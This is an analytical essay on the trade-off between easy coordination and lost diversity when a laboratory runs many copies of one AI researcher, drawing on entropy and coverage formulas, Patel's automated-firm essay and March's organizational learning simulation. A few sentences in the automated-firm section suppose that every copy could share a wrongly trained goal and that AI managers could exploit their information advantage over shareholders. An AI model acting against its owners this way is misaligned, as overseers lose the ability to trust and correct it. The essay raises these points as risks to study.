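# Running Many Copies of One AI Researcher: Coordination Advantages and Diversity Costs

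## What copies of one model share, and how diversity is measured

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human direction. It is built on a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, including code and commands to other software. Training a human scientist takes decades, but starting another copy of an existing automated researcher requires little beyond computing time, so a laboratory that wants more automated research will probably run many copies of the same one. How much research it gets for its money depends on what those copies have in common.

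A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. They store what the model has learned, including both facts and habits. A copy is one running instance of the model. Every copy has the same weights, but each has its own prompt (the text it starts from, such as a task description), its own context (everything it has since read or written) and its own random sampling. The model uses its weights to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with identical prompts therefore soon write different things, and because each continues from what it has already written, a small early difference can grow.

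Two copies sample their outputs separately, but from the same probabilities as long as their texts are the same. A researcher's prior is what that researcher is inclined to believe or try before seeing new evidence. Copies start with the same prior, so they share the same biases.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe three ways to make AI agents differ: more randomness in sampling, prompts that assign different perspectives, and different underlying models, with different training data or architectures. Only the first two are available to copies of one model. It is less clear how much difference a prompt can make. Singer and Garzino Demo expect an agent prompted as an economist and one prompted as a political theorist to bring different methods to the same crisis. They also warn that a model told to criticize its own work is still limited by its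 training, so the critic will generally have the same gaps in knowledge, such as one about a chemical interaction. Both claims can hold if a prompt changes which part of its knowledge a copy draws on but adds little that the model never learned.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of sixteen AI researchers that all run on one model, with the same tools and problem description. Each has a different disciplinary background and keeps its own history and private notes between investigations, so that their differences can build up.

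The program around the model also affects how varied its ideas are. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's model o3 inside two such programs on a set of machine-learning competition tasks. In one program, two standard techniques (boosted decision trees and convolutional networks) made up 70% of the first ideas. In the other, four kinds of approach made up 68%. Both programs used the same weights, so the weights alone do not determine how widely a copy's ideas spread.

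### Senses of "the same AI"

People call two AIs "the same" for several reasons, and the reasons come apart in practice.

Two AIs are copies in the strict sense if they have the same weights. They may instead share only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and differ in their later training. Both kinds of sharing mainly affect diversity, because models get their inclinations from training. Using models from different developers may not increase diversity much either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that research hypotheses from different companies' models resembled one another nearly as closely as repeated answers from one model. Shared weights probably also help coordination a little, since one copy's notes use the terms another would have used, but they don't give a copy access to what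 another has just found.

Copies need a common context or a common memory for that. If a laboratory duplicates a copy halfway through its work, context included, the new copy starts with everything the old one had read, so nobody has to brief it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal for labelling AI systems, counts such a branch as a separate instance. The drawback is that both copies continue the same train of thought. A shared memory is a store of findings, such as a forum or a synced folder, that every copy can read and write. It helps coordination most directly, but it can either reduce or increase diversity, because a copy that reads which approach is in the lead can join it or leave it to the others.

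Scholars disagree about which kind of sameness makes an AI one individual. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ties the individual to the memory thread of a conversation. *The Pando Problem* discusses that kind of view alongside another, in which all the conversations running on one set of weights are a single individual. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, asks whether an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself would legally be one agent or seventeen. Its answer depends on whether they pursue one coherent set of goals. A laboratory needs to know how far the copies' ideas and mistakes overlap, and it can measure that without deciding how many individuals it is running.

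### Two claims that can both be true

The case for copies, including the idea of a company staffed by them, rests on how easily they coordinate. Coordination cost is the time and quality lost when several workers must inform, trust, wait for and fit in with one another. Singer and Garzino Demo write that mixed human teams face overhead, friction in communication, and tension between people with different methods and assumptions, and they argue that AI agents do not directly inherit these burdens. Their argument is about teams of different models, and it draws on human research without measuring any AI team. But it should hold at least as well for copies, which start with the same knowledge and can read each other's notes in full.

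The case against running many copies is that they explore less. Exploration means trying new approaches, and exploitation means refining the best approach known so far. An experiment used for one is not available for the other, but a group needs both. Without exploitation it never develops any method properly, and without exploration it may perfect a mediocre one. A group that settles on a mediocre method before testing better ones has converged prematurely. Copies seem prone to this because they are likely to find the same first idea attractive.

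The two claims are compatible. A group with little diversity may share its few findings very well, but easy communication does not give it anything new to share.

The evidence that more diversity helps is mixed. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between the variety of an agent's ideas and the share of its attempts that won a medal on the competition tasks. Some of that correlation may only reflect model quality, because the stronger models formed one cluster and the weaker ones another. So they also tested a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 tasks, and performance fell when the prompt asked for similar ideas instead of different ones. However, *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 tasks and finds no significant link between the diversity of their solutions and their final results, though six agents are too few for this to be more than weak evidence. Greedy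 search, which keeps improving the current best solution, tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search did better where they were scarce, which makes sense. Both studies looked at agents working alone, so for a team of copies they show only that a narrow range of ideas can hurt, and that the harm depends on how hard good ideas are to find.

### Idea entropy

Three measures help quantify this. The figures below are illustrative, with inputs chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

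To count how many different things a group is trying, researchers sort its ideas into approach families, which are categories of method such as self-training or data filtering. Idea entropy then measures how evenly the ideas spread over the families:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i, and H is measured in bits. If a group divides its ideas equally among eight families, each share is 1/8, the base-2 logarithm of 1/8 is −3, and H is 8 × (1/8) × 3 = 3 bits. If every idea is in one family, H is 0.

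If 70% of a group's ideas fall in one family and 3% fall in each of ten others, the dominant family contributes 0.36 bits and the rest contribute 1.52 together. H is then about 1.88 bits, compared with 3.46 for an even spread over the eleven families. Raising 2 to the power H converts bits back into a number of families, in this case about 3.7. The group is as diverse as one that divides its ideas equally among three or four families, although its ideas fall in all eleven. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) uses the same conversion to compute what it calls an effective proposal count, and reports that ten parallel agents with identical prompts still bunched their ideas.

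Entropy figures from studies with different numbers of families aren't directly comparable, because the maximum entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of families. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sorts methods into eight families, for a maximum of 3 bits, while *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) uses eleven, for a maximum of 3.46. An entropy of 2 bits therefore means a more even spread in the first study than in the second. Dividing by the maximum corrects for this, but group size also limits entropy. Nine copies with one current idea each can occupy at most nine families, so H can't exceed 3.17 bits however many families are on the list. The figures also depend on a judgment about how to define the families, since a coarse list hides real differences and a very fine one makes every small variation look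 like a new direction.

### Families covered by n copies

Entropy describes the shares and takes no account of how many copies there are. A laboratory that is looking for a method that works may care more about how many families get at least one try. If each copy picks a family independently, with probability pᵢ for family i, the chance that all n copies miss that family is (1−pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of families tried is therefore

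Σ (1 − (1−pᵢ)ⁿ)

With nine copies and eleven equally likely families, each family has a 58% chance of being tried at least once, and the group covers about 6.3 families on average. With the lopsided shares from before, the favourite is almost certain to be tried, each of the other ten has a 24% chance, and the group covers about 3.4 on average.

Running more copies can make up for some of this. Twenty-five copies with the lopsided prior also cover about 6.3 families, so here the shared inclination nearly triples the number of copies the laboratory needs for the same breadth. Very unusual ideas require far more copies. If the model picks some family once in 10,000 draws, a thousand copies have less than a 10% chance of trying it even once, and no number of copies will reach a family that the model never picks.

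The formula assumes that copies pick independently, which they don't when they read a shared memory. If they converge on whatever scored well early, they cover fewer families than the formula predicts. But if the laboratory assigns each of the nine copies a different family, they cover nine, well above the 6.3 expected by chance even from an unbiased group. Easy coordination can therefore make up for some of the missing diversity, if someone uses it to spread the copies out.

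Coverage is also useful only if the laboratory can recognize a success. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show this for many answers drawn from one model. More draws keep raising the chance that at least one answer is correct, but without a reliable check the user still has to choose among them, and the most common answer may be wrong. Coverage therefore helps more in research with a clear test score than in research where someone has to judge which result to believe.

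### The effective number of independent opinions

Judging is where shared errors do the most damage. Suppose that a laboratory asks n copies to assess the same piece of work and averages their verdicts. If their errors were independent, the variance of the average would be 1/n of a single copy's. Let ρ be the average correlation between two copies' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. The variance is then (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n of a single copy's, and the n copies are worth

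n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent opinions. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from one household give answers more alike than those of strangers, so that interviewing the whole household yields less information than the head count suggests.

With ρ = 0.3, 100 copies count as 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent opinions. Ten copies already count as 2.7, and a thousand still count as only 3.3, because the value cannot exceed 1/ρ. Extra copies therefore soon add almost nothing as opinions, but they still add coverage, since they keep reaching new families as long as the model has some chance of picking them.

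Copies of one model make correlated errors even when each is sampled separately. Bay and Yearick found that most of this correlation came from differences between problems, some of which the model usually gets right and some of which it usually gets wrong. Repeated attempts at the same problem were close to independent. Sampling again does little for a problem the model usually gets wrong, and several reviewers built on one model could all miss the same flaw for the same reason.

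The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to majority voting. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) does too, but treats it as the simplest baseline, suited to judgments that are either right or wrong. On open questions, the wrong answers may scatter, and the correct answer can then win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other answer. But Bay and Yearick point out that when a model's most common answer is wrong, extra votes only make that answer more certain to win.

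Coverage is the right measure for a search, where one success is enough, and the effective number of opinions is the right measure for averaging judgments. The same group can score very differently on the two. A hundred copies with the lopsided prior, choosing independently, would try about 10.5 of the eleven families on average, though about seventy of the copies would be working on the favourite. If the same hundred copies judged the results, with errors correlated at 0.3, their average judgment would be only as reliable as that of a little over three independent reviewers.

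## The proposal for a company staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) makes the fullest case for the coordination advantage. Patel, best known for interviewing AI researchers, developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a hypothetical company in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do basically anything a human can. Patel thinks people pay too much attention to how clever one AI will be and too little to what a group of AIs gains from being digital. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such companies will work.

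The idea is older than language models. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, computer models of particular people's brains, in which employers make many copies of the most productive workers. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that emulations with shared values might cooperate so closely that they would accept their own deletion when it served the group. Patel instead writes about descendants of today's language models, whose goals come from training.

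### What copying would save a company

Companies struggle to find and train good people. Patel asks what Google could do with a million AI software engineers, each with the skills, judgment and tacit knowledge (know-how that people use but find hard to write down) of its most celebrated engineers. Because one training run serves every copy, the company could also spend far more on training the model than on training any one employee. Copying preserves tacit knowledge only if it is in the model's weights or in files that a new copy can read. If an AI learned it over months on one job, the company would have to copy the context from those months too.

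Hiring would then depend on computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the number of copies a laboratory can run as AK/c, where K is the computing power it spends on running AIs, A is how efficiently its software uses that power, and c is what one copy needs. But automated researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If copies are a poor substitute for experiments, doubling the copies without adding computing power for experiments will leave output well short of double, however well the copies work together.

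Copying should make training cheaper in another way, because whatever helps one copy is likely to help the rest. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about human clones on Gwern Branwen's website, describes schools whose teachers have taught thousands of nearly identical students and can predict what each new one will misunderstand. A company could refine a prompt or working instructions in the same way. But the essay adds that methods tuned to one kind of person may not work on anyone else. Similarly, a company that switched to a new model might have to redo much of the tuning.

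New colleagues also need time to learn who is good at what and whose judgment to trust. Patel would avoid this by copying whole teams that already work well together and assigning the copies to a thousand different projects at once. His examples include the early staff of SpaceX. He assumes that such a team succeeded because of its members. Some famous teams were probably also lucky, since people only notice them after they have succeeded, and a copied team would not inherit the luck. A company of AIs could test how much luck had mattered by running the same team on twenty projects and counting the successes.

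Patel expects copying to change management even more than other kinds of work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so Patel imagines copies of an "AI Sundar" replacing all 30,000 middle managers. The copies would review every code change and write every product's strategy. This would remove much of the delay and distortion from passing decisions through layers of managers with different priorities.

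More chips let the company run more managers, but they don't let any one manager keep the whole company in mind. If 30,000 copies each read a different part of the company's work, they will know different things by the end of the day. They may make similar judgments when they have the same information, but somebody still has to get it to them, and sharing everything with everyone takes a lot of reading. If a thousand copies each write one page an hour and read everything the others write, they read 999,000 pages an hour between them.

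Uniform judgment is also risky in research. Singer and Garzino Demo warn that a cautious manager in charge of a single hierarchy might suppress an unlikely idea before anyone could develop it. A human researcher whose manager rejects an idea can sometimes find another manager who likes it, but copies of one manager would tend to reject the same ideas.

Employees also have their own interests, such as promotion or an easy week, so companies spend money on supervision and bonuses to keep them working for the company's benefit. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Patel claims that AI employees would not have it, which assumes that training has given the model the company's goals. Shared weights make copies likely to agree with one another, but not necessarily with the owners, and if training instils the wrong goal, every copy has it. Patel makes a large exception in a footnote, where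 he expects the problem to get worse between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know roughly nothing. Prompts can also create conflicts. For example, two copies told to maximize the scores of rival projects have a reason to compete for the same chips.

The last problem is that a human executive relies on filtered reports, such as summaries and dashboards, and learns little of what employees see every day. Patel proposes a central "mega-Sundar" that absorbs what all the copies learn, through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or changes to its weights. He predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This assumes that a model can combine lessons from many copies without losing or garbling them. Written summaries are also filtered, so if the company relies on them, its main advantage is that mega-Sundar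 can read far more of them than Pichai can. Patel concedes in a footnote that a narrow channel such as text can be useful, because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

Most of these examples involve many separate tasks, such as different products, code changes and customers. Consistency is valuable there, and copies seldom duplicate one another because someone has already divided up the work. An open research question has no such division, so copies have to choose what to try and may choose the same thing. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which two agents with shared notes submitted the same improvement to a program two minutes apart, because one of them had read the shared log only at the start of its session.

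Patel also argues that larger populations have historically come up with more ideas, and he expects AI companies to have enormous populations. But the people in those populations differed from one another, so it isn't obvious that a million copies would come up with as many ideas as a million people.

### Ava and the exponent γ

In the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, users discussed how much each extra copy should count. The forum user cdkg wrote the post to announce a paper co-written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization. The paper defends the hypothesis that technological progress will become very rapid once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

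A commenter objected to the paper's default assumption that γ = 1, which the commenter takes to mean that the number of "AI researchers" scales linearly with effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). If each copy needs a fixed amount of effective compute, the number of copies always scales linearly. The dispute is therefore about how much research the copies are worth, which cdkg's reply describes as "quality-weighted research effort". If that effort grows as n^γ, where n is the number of copies, 100 copies count as 100 researchers at γ = 1 and as 10 at γ = 0.5.

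The commenter first argued that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its results twice as good. According to the commenter, OpenAI's figures show that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power. cdkg replied that copies of a researcher work on many tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. The commenter answered that quality matters more than quantity in research and doubted that five instances of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good.

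cdkg also offered a thought experiment about a talented machine-learning researcher called Ava. Suppose that a laboratory could duplicate her. It could then make n copies of Ava or hire n additional engineers. The copies would arrive with no new ideas, training or background, but cdkg does not think this would limit them much, because engineers can retrain and come up with new ideas. The hires, on the other hand, come from a fixed pool of talent. As the laboratory works through the pool, each new engineer tends to be worse than the last, while every copy is as good as Ava. cdkg concludes that γ is approximately 1, given the flexibility that people assume when they talk about a human-level digital researcher.

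The commenter accepted that a couple of extra Avas would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. The commenter thought a large software company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it did. Singer and Garzino Demo describe a similar failure among economists. They write that nearly every major economic model failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis because economists made the same assumptions about market stability and the spread of risk.

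Copies can be a better choice than hires even when γ is well below 1, so comparing the two does not establish that γ is near 1. Suppose 100 hires are on average half as good as Ava and never duplicate one another's work. They are worth 50 Avas, and 100 copies match them only if γ is about 0.85. At γ = 0.5, the copies are worth 10 Avas, which is more than the hires are worth only if the hires average less than a tenth of her ability. The case for γ near 1 therefore depends mostly on the claim that copies can retrain and have new ideas.

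Some evidence suggests that as more human researchers are hired, the new ones tend to be less able. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort in a year speeds up research only about 30 times, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.74. The usual explanation is that researchers duplicate one another's work, but the paper cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent loss comes from a decline in researchers' average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies would not have this decline in ability. If that closes half of the gap between 0.74 and 1, the exponent becomes 0.87, and 100 times the effort speeds up research about 55 times. Copies would still face the rest of the gap. Dividing up the work well could shrink it, and a shared prior could make it larger than it is for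 humans.

Economists usually write this exponent as λ. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it in a standard equation for the growth of ideas:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software and Ȧ is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, L is computing power multiplied by A. With fixed computing power, Ȧ is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and progress is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. If β were 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, progress would be faster than exponential at λ = 0.87 and slower than exponential at λ = 0.5. The amount of duplication among copies could therefore decide whether automated research produces faster-than-exponential progress. A modeller can set γ to 1, on the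 grounds that every copy is as able as the first, and still account for duplication through λ. Lowering both for the same duplication would count it twice.

The exponent also depends on what one counts. Under the earlier lopsided prior, one copy tries one approach family and 100 copies try about 10.5 of the eleven, which gives an exponent of 0.51. Further copies add almost nothing because hardly any families are left. If the same 100 copies worked through a list of 100 separate experiments, they would do nearly 100 times the work of one copy. So cdkg is probably close to right about work that someone can divide up in advance, and the commenter is probably close to right about the search for a new approach.

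Early data from AI systems fit diminishing returns, but they don't give a clean value for γ. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), one automated laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached a final accuracy of 78.2%, while three working in parallel wrote 120 papers in total and reached 79.8%. The parallel laboratories reached the same levels of accuracy sooner, but they wrote three times as many papers to gain 1.6 percentage points, and *AgentRxiv* reports that they may sometimes have duplicated one another's experiments. Accuracy often gets harder to improve as it rises, though, so a single laboratory might also have gained little from another 80 papers.

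### Where copies could get new ideas

One proposed remedy is retraining, in which a laboratory could give each copy different literature to read so that the copies would know different things. But they would still judge what they read with the same weights, so a prejudice against some kind of idea could survive in all of them. cdkg's confidence also depends on assuming that the AI is as flexible as a human engineer. The commenter suspected that this treats the AI as a "little guy in the computer", when real systems may have quite different strengths and weaknesses. If "human-level researcher" means an AI that can rethink its approach as well as Ava can, then its copies can do so by definition, and the disagreement is about whether laboratories will run that kind of AI.

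A language model may also have more ways of approaching a problem than Ava does. It has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, while she has had one education and one career. But the laboratory benefits only if the copies use more than the most likely approach. Different prompts might draw out the others, and this is easy to test.

Copies could also diverge with experience. If each keeps its own notes and works on its own problems, two copies may approach a new problem quite differently after a year. But they would also be harder to coordinate, because they would have to brief one another and one might doubt a result that the other finds obvious. Under Patel's plan, copies would have little chance to diverge because they would continually absorb everything the others have learned. A company that wants both diversity and easy coordination would have to let its copies work apart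 for a while before they pool their results, and accept that some will work on problems that another copy has already solved.

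## March's 1991 model of an organization that learns too fast

If copies become different only by working apart, a group that pools everything at once may end up knowing less than one that pools slowly. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, found this effect in a computer simulation of a human organization. The simulated organization has a shared set of beliefs, called its code, which represents the procedures, rules and norms that hold a real organization's beliefs. Members adopt beliefs from the code, and the organization revises the code to match its better-informed members. The closest equivalent for a team of copies is a shared memory, and copies that read and accept everything in it would be extremely fast learners.

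### How the simulation works

Reality is a string of m items, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. An item can stand for any question with two possible answers, such as whether a certain training method works. Each of the n members holds a belief of +1, −1 or 0 about every item, where 0 means no opinion. The three values are equally likely at the start, so the average member is right about a third of the items, wrong about a third and has no opinion on the rest. The code starts at 0 on every item. March used 30 items and 50 members, and averaged 80 runs for each setting.

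Two rates control the learning. The first, p₁, is how readily members adopt the code, which March calls socialization. The second, p₂, is how readily the code changes to match the members who know more than it does. Each period has three steps:

1. Count how many items each member has right and how many the code has right. The members who beat the code form the superior group.
2. On each item, take a vote in the superior group, ignoring blanks. If the winning answer differs from the code's, change the code to the winning answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the winning margin.
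3. On each item where the code has an opinion, give every member who disagrees or is blank the code's answer with probability p₁, drawing separately for each member and item.

Steps 2 and 3 both use the beliefs from the start of the period. With p₂ = 0.5, a margin of one vote changes the code half the time and a margin of five changes it 97% of the time. March defines k slightly differently and does not explain how to count blanks, so step 2 follows later replications.

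Members influence one another only through the code. The simulation ends when they all agree with it. If they agree on a wrong answer, the mistake is permanent, because the code changes only when someone in the superior group disagrees with it.

The best of 50 members starts with about 16 of the 30 items right, but with good settings the code ends with 24 or more right because it combines correct beliefs from different members. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, is therefore wrong to write that without experiments a group can never know more than its best-informed member did at the start. Groups in Rodan's own version of the simulation also do much better than that.

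### Fifty identical members and three different ones

Now suppose that all the members are identical. There are six items, and every member is right about the first three, wrong about the fourth and blank on the last two. The code starts blank, so every member is right about more items than the code, and they all vote the same way. With 50 members and p₂ = 0.5, the code almost certainly copies all four opinions in the first period. Nobody votes on the last two items, so the code stays blank on them.

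The code now has three of the six items right, and so does every member. No member has more right than the code, so the superior group is empty and the code can't change again. The members can't learn from the code either, because it contains only what they already believed. Learning therefore stops, and changing p₁ or adding members makes no difference. With one member, the code would also have reached three of six, though it might have needed a few more periods to get there.

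Three members with different beliefs can do much better, even if each of them knows no more than before. In this example, every member is again right about three items, wrong about one and blank on two:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | wrong | right | right | right | blank | blank |
| Second member | right | wrong | right | blank | right | blank |
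| Third member | right | right | wrong | blank | blank | right |
| Winning answer | right | right | right | right | right | right |

On the first three items, two members outvote the one who is wrong. On the last three, only one member has an opinion, and it is correct. If p₂ = 1, so that the code always takes the winning answer, the code has all six items right after one period, and the members then learn the correct answers from it. With a lower p₂, a margin of one vote would sometimes fail to change the code, so the result would depend partly on luck.

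The example works because the three members make different mistakes. If they had all been wrong about the same item, the code would have copied the mistake and nobody could have corrected it. Three copies of one model are more likely to share a mistake in this way than three people with different training.

### Why slow learners leave the group knowing more

Most groups fall between these two extremes. Their members start with different beliefs but lose those differences as they adopt the code. March found that the group ends up knowing more when members adopt the code slowly, and knows the most when the code also learns quickly from them. If members adopt the code quickly, the group does better when the code learns slowly.

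A member who learns quickly from the code usually gains, because the code soon becomes more accurate than the average member's beliefs. But the member may also give up a correct belief that the code doesn't yet contain. If everyone does this before the belief enters the code, the group loses it permanently.

Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, makes this precise by cutting reality down to a single item. Suppose that the code is wrong about it and exactly one member is right. Let p be the chance per period that the member adopts the code's view, and q the chance that the code learns from the member. Three things can happen in a period:

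- With probability q, the code learns the right answer, and everyone else eventually follows.
- With probability p(1 − q), the code doesn't learn and the member gives up the right answer. Nobody is then left to teach it to the group.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), nothing changes, and the same chances apply in the next period.

The group therefore ends up right with probability

q / (p + q − pq)

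With q = 0.5, the group ends up right 91% of the time if the member adopts the code slowly (p = 0.1), but only 53% of the time if the member adopts it quickly (p = 0.9). Once the code is right, the other members will all eventually reach the right answer, and a higher p only gets them there sooner.

In this one-item version, a higher q always helps. This differs from March's result for fast members, probably because anyone who knows more than the code about a single item must be right about it. With 30 items, a member can know more than the code overall and still be wrong about some of them, so a code that learns quickly also picks up mistakes quickly. If the members then copy those mistakes immediately, nobody is left to correct them.

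Other researchers have rebuilt the full simulation and found the same pattern. Rodan worked with March's original program. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, worked from the published description and ran each setting 10,000 times. They later obtained the program and found steps in it that the article doesn't mention. They left these steps out because they conflict with March's stated assumptions, and the numbers changed only slightly. For this reason, Chanda and Miller (2019) argue in *Replicating agent-based models Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study* that publishing a program is not enough, and that somebody also has to rebuild the model without looking at the program to check whether the two match.

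*A Computational Study Explaining Processes Underlying Phase Transition* (Chanda and McKelvey, 2018) gives exact figures for 30 items, 50 members and p₂ = 0.5. The table lists the share of items the code has right at the end. In the mixed groups, some members have p₁ = 0.9 and the others 0.1. Members of the misinformed group start with more wrong beliefs than right ones.

| Average p₁ | All members learn at the same rate | Mix of fast and slow learners | Mix, misinformed members |
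|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 81.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 78.6% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 | 69.8% | 72.7% | 34.9% |

When all members learn at the same rate, raising that rate from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves the group with about three fewer of its 30 items. Fast learning therefore does real harm here, but it doesn't ruin a group whose members start out different.

### Mixing fast and slow learners

March also found that, for any average learning rate, a mix of fast and slow learners does better than a group in which everyone learns at that rate. The difference is largest in the middle of the range, where it is between one and two items.

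Jo's version helps explain this. Take a case where two members are right, the code is wrong, and q = 0.5. If both members adopt the code at a rate of 0.5, Jo's formula gives the group a 76% chance of ending up right. If one has a rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average rate is the same but the chance rises to 91%. Only one member has to keep the right answer for the code to be corrected, and the slow learner is likely enough to keep it that the fast learner hardly matters.

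A human organization may struggle to find people willing to learn slowly. Before the group reaches agreement, slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge, but fast learners know more because they copy the code as it improves. March points out that nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly while others learn fast. Mintz and Fu (2022), in *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, find a similar conflict in a quite different model, in which exploration rates evolve by natural selection. In one of their games, populations that explore more do better, but selection still favours individuals that explore less.

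A laboratory that runs copies can avoid this problem more easily, because it decides what each copy reads. It could give most copies the shared memory from the start and keep a few away from it until they have results of their own. The conflict could return if the laboratory rewarded each copy for its own score after a short run, because a copy would often score highest by joining the leading approach.

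### Turnover

Replacing members is another way to keep variety. March gave each member a fixed chance of leaving each period and filled each vacancy with a recruit who had random beliefs. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but they are occasionally right about something the code has wrong, whereas most of what an experienced member knows is already in the code.

After 20 periods, moderate turnover improved the code when members learned quickly (p₁ = 0.9). When they learned slowly, turnover made the code worse, because the group already had enough variety and members left before they had learned much.

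Turnover matters more when reality changes. In one version of March's model, each item had a 2% chance of flipping every period. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then declined until it was no better than chance, because members who all agree with the code cannot notice that it is out of date. Replacing 10% of members per period kept the code moderately accurate. In Jo's solution for a single member with p = q = 0.5, the best turnover is about 14% per period if reality has a 2% chance of being redrawn at random, and about 26% if the chance is 10%.

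In Rodan's version, the best turnover rate in an unchanging world was only about 1% per period. Turnover at its best rate raised knowledge by 8% on average in an unchanging world and by 42% in a changing one. Rodan found that once turnover passed about 3% in the unchanging world, fast learners did better than slow ones. Fast learning does harm by using up variety, so it becomes an advantage if something else keeps supplying more of it.

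A new copy is a poor substitute for March's recruits, because it has the same prior as the copy it replaces. In the example of the identical members, replacing all fifty with new copies would change nothing. A new copy can still help if it gets a different prompt, or if the others have abandoned a good idea that the model tends to have at the start. March adds that recruits who resemble the current code bring much less variety, and a new copy that starts by reading the whole shared memory would soon resemble the code.

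### When fast learning wins

Slow learning helps only if the members' differing beliefs include enough correct ones. Chanda and McKelvey created a misinformed group by overwriting 15% of each member's beliefs with wrong answers. Its members start right on about 28% of the items and wrong on about 43%. When most members learn fast, the group ends with 34.9% of the items right, twice as many as when most learn slowly.

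The difference begins with the first vote. In an ordinary group, right and wrong beliefs are equally common, so the first vote leaves the code right on 40% of the items and wrong on 40%. Only members who are right on more than 40% can vote next, and their vote makes the code right on 60%. In the misinformed group, the first vote leaves the code right on 7% and wrong on 84%. Almost every member is right on more than 7%, so badly informed members keep voting, and the next vote leaves the code wrong on 87%.

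Members who copy this code lose correct beliefs. If most members learn fast, the fast learners catch up with the slow ones by the eighth period, when the slow learners still have correct beliefs on 23% of the items. If most learn slowly, catching up takes 30 periods, and by then the slow learners' share has fallen to 14%. Chanda and McKelvey conclude that quick agreement shortens the time in which members can learn the code's mistakes.

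Chanda and colleagues found that fast learning begins to outperform slow learning when about 10% of beliefs have been overwritten, which leaves members with correct beliefs on about 30% of the items and wrong beliefs on about 40%. This is close to March's starting point, so his advice to learn slowly depends on members not being misinformed on average.

It isn't a strong argument for fast learning, though. Even the better misinformed group ends with only 35% of the items right, while coin flips would get 50%. If training has given a model mostly wrong beliefs about some subject, its copies need evidence from outside the group to correct them, because they can't do it by pooling those beliefs, however fast they learn.

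### Researchers who run experiments

March's members never get such evidence. He writes that "Neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality", and members learn only by copying one another through the code. Automated researchers run experiments, and this difference is the main limit of the analogy. It removes the most pessimistic result, because fifty identical copies can test the two blank items and so need not stop at three correct out of six. They can also discover their mistake about the fourth item, but only if one of them tests it, and copies that are all sure of the answer have little reason to.

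For research, then, the copies' shared sense of what is worth testing matters more than their shared starting beliefs. Suppose each of 50 copies chooses one question to test and has a 2% chance of choosing the fourth item. The chance that at least one copy chooses it is 64%. If the shared memory lists that item as settled and this lowers each copy's chance to 0.1%, the group's chance falls to 5%.

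Rodan tested something similar by adding experiments to March's model. In each experiment, a member switches one belief to +1 or −1 at random, which may raise or lower the member's overall score. This guessing worked best when members could guess about any item, including those the code had already settled. When they could guess only where the code was blank, they soon had almost nothing left to try, and if they also learned fast, the guesses had no noticeable effect. In a changing world, only unrestricted guessing kept knowledge at a useful level. Real experiments give much better information than random guesses, but they can't correct a settled belief unless someone tests it.

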